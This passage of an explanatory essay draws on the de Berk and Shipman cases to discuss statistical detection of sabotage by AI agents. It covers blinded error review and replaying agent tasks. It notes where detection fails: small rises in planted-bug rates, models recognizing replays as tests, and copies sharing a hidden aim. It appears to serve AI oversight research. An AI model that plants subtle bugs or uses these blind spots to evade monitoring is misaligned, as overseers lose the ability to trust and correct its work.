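Meester and colleagues dropped the children's hospital and analyzed only the Red Cross wards, so that they would not test a suspicion on the same data that raised it. This gave a chance of about 1 in 45. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) say in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, that the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25.

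The appeal court said in 2004 that it did not rely on statistical calculations. But by Gill and colleagues' account, it looked for convincing proof of only one or two murders and treated the others as proven because so many incidents on de Berk's shifts seemed very improbable. This resembles the earlier argument that a company that catches an agent stealing secrets should be more suspicious of the agent's bugs. The argument is sound if the first finding is solid. Here, the toxicological evidence for the first finding was weak, so the conclusions about the other deaths were unsound too. De Berk was acquitted in 2010.

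### How to investigate a cluster

Green and colleagues recommend that people who classify deaths not know which ones the suspect could have caused. Expectations affect people's judgment without their noticing, so telling them to be unbiased isn't enough. In one experiment, forensic pathologists who read the same autopsy findings were more or less likely to call a child's death a homicide depending on the child's race and caregiver.

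For an AI agent, this means reviewers should decide whether each action is an error, and how serious it is, before learning which agent took it. Someone else should then compare the totals. In the earlier example, a saboteur raised its error rate from 5% to 6%. Reviewers who distrust an honest agent could produce the same rise by counting one more borderline case in every hundred actions. Trust can also lower the count, as it did when Banks read Shipman's records. Banks was too close to Shipman to judge the records impartially, and did not have the death rates to compare.

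The report also warns against treating an improbable cluster as proof. With millions of medical workers in the world, a one-in-10-million coincidence is likely to happen to somebody. Known serial killers are so rare that Green and colleagues put the odds that any particular worker is one, before other evidence, at around one in millions. Even a cluster that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance could therefore be a coincidence.

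Aart de Vos, a Dutch econometrician, tried to combine all the evidence against de Berk in this way. He started with a probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000, gave the cluster of incidents a likelihood ratio of 7,000, and added the toxicology, her diary and her refusal to confess. His result was about 90%. Meester and colleagues consider his numbers hard to justify. On assumptions that favor the defense, they calculate a likelihood ratio of about 25 from the Red Cross data alone. Replacing 7,000 with 25 would lower de Vos's result to 3%.

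A cluster can still be a good reason to investigate, provided that investigators consider explanations besides murder and chance. A rise in deaths on one English neonatal ward looked suspicious until a statistician found the date it began and a doctor recognized it as the day the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier. Green and colleagues argue that if a careful investigation finds no other evidence of misconduct, that may be a strong sign that the cluster has an innocent cause. The same lack of evidence would be a much weaker sign in the case of bugs that look like accidents.

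### Replaying the work of an AI agent

Investigators could not rerun de Berk's shifts with another nurse and the same patients, but a company can give an identical copy of a model the same task as often as it likes and change one detail at a time. For the evaluation script that dropped long answers, the company could repeat both the original task and a version in which the agent has no apparent reason to favor either result. If the bug appears in 30% of the original runs and 5% of the altered ones, about 80 runs of each would reliably reveal the difference. If both versions are equally hard, task difficulty would not explain that difference.

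Replaying works less well for small effects. Distinguishing an error rate of 6% from one of 5% would take about 20,000 runs of each version. The model may also behave differently if it recognizes the replay as a test, and the AISI researchers found that models could often do so when asked.

Comparing a model's copies with each other may also fail to reveal sabotage. Shipman stood out against a thousand other doctors, most of whom were presumably honest. Copies of one model may all have the same hidden aim, so none would stand out.

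Deaths are much easier to count than subtle errors. A death leaves a body and a certificate, which is why Baker could estimate the number of Shipman's victims so closely. Even so, the police in 1998 received only about 20 of the 31 certificates they had asked for. An agent's errors are more like the incidents in de Berk's case, because someone has to notice them and decide that they count. Suppose an honest agent makes errors in 5% of its actions and reviewers find 60% of them, so the recorded rate is 3%. If the reviewers look more carefully and find 72%, the recorded rate rises to 3.6%. It would rise by the same amount if reviewers still found 60% but the agent started planting bugs in another 1% of its actions.
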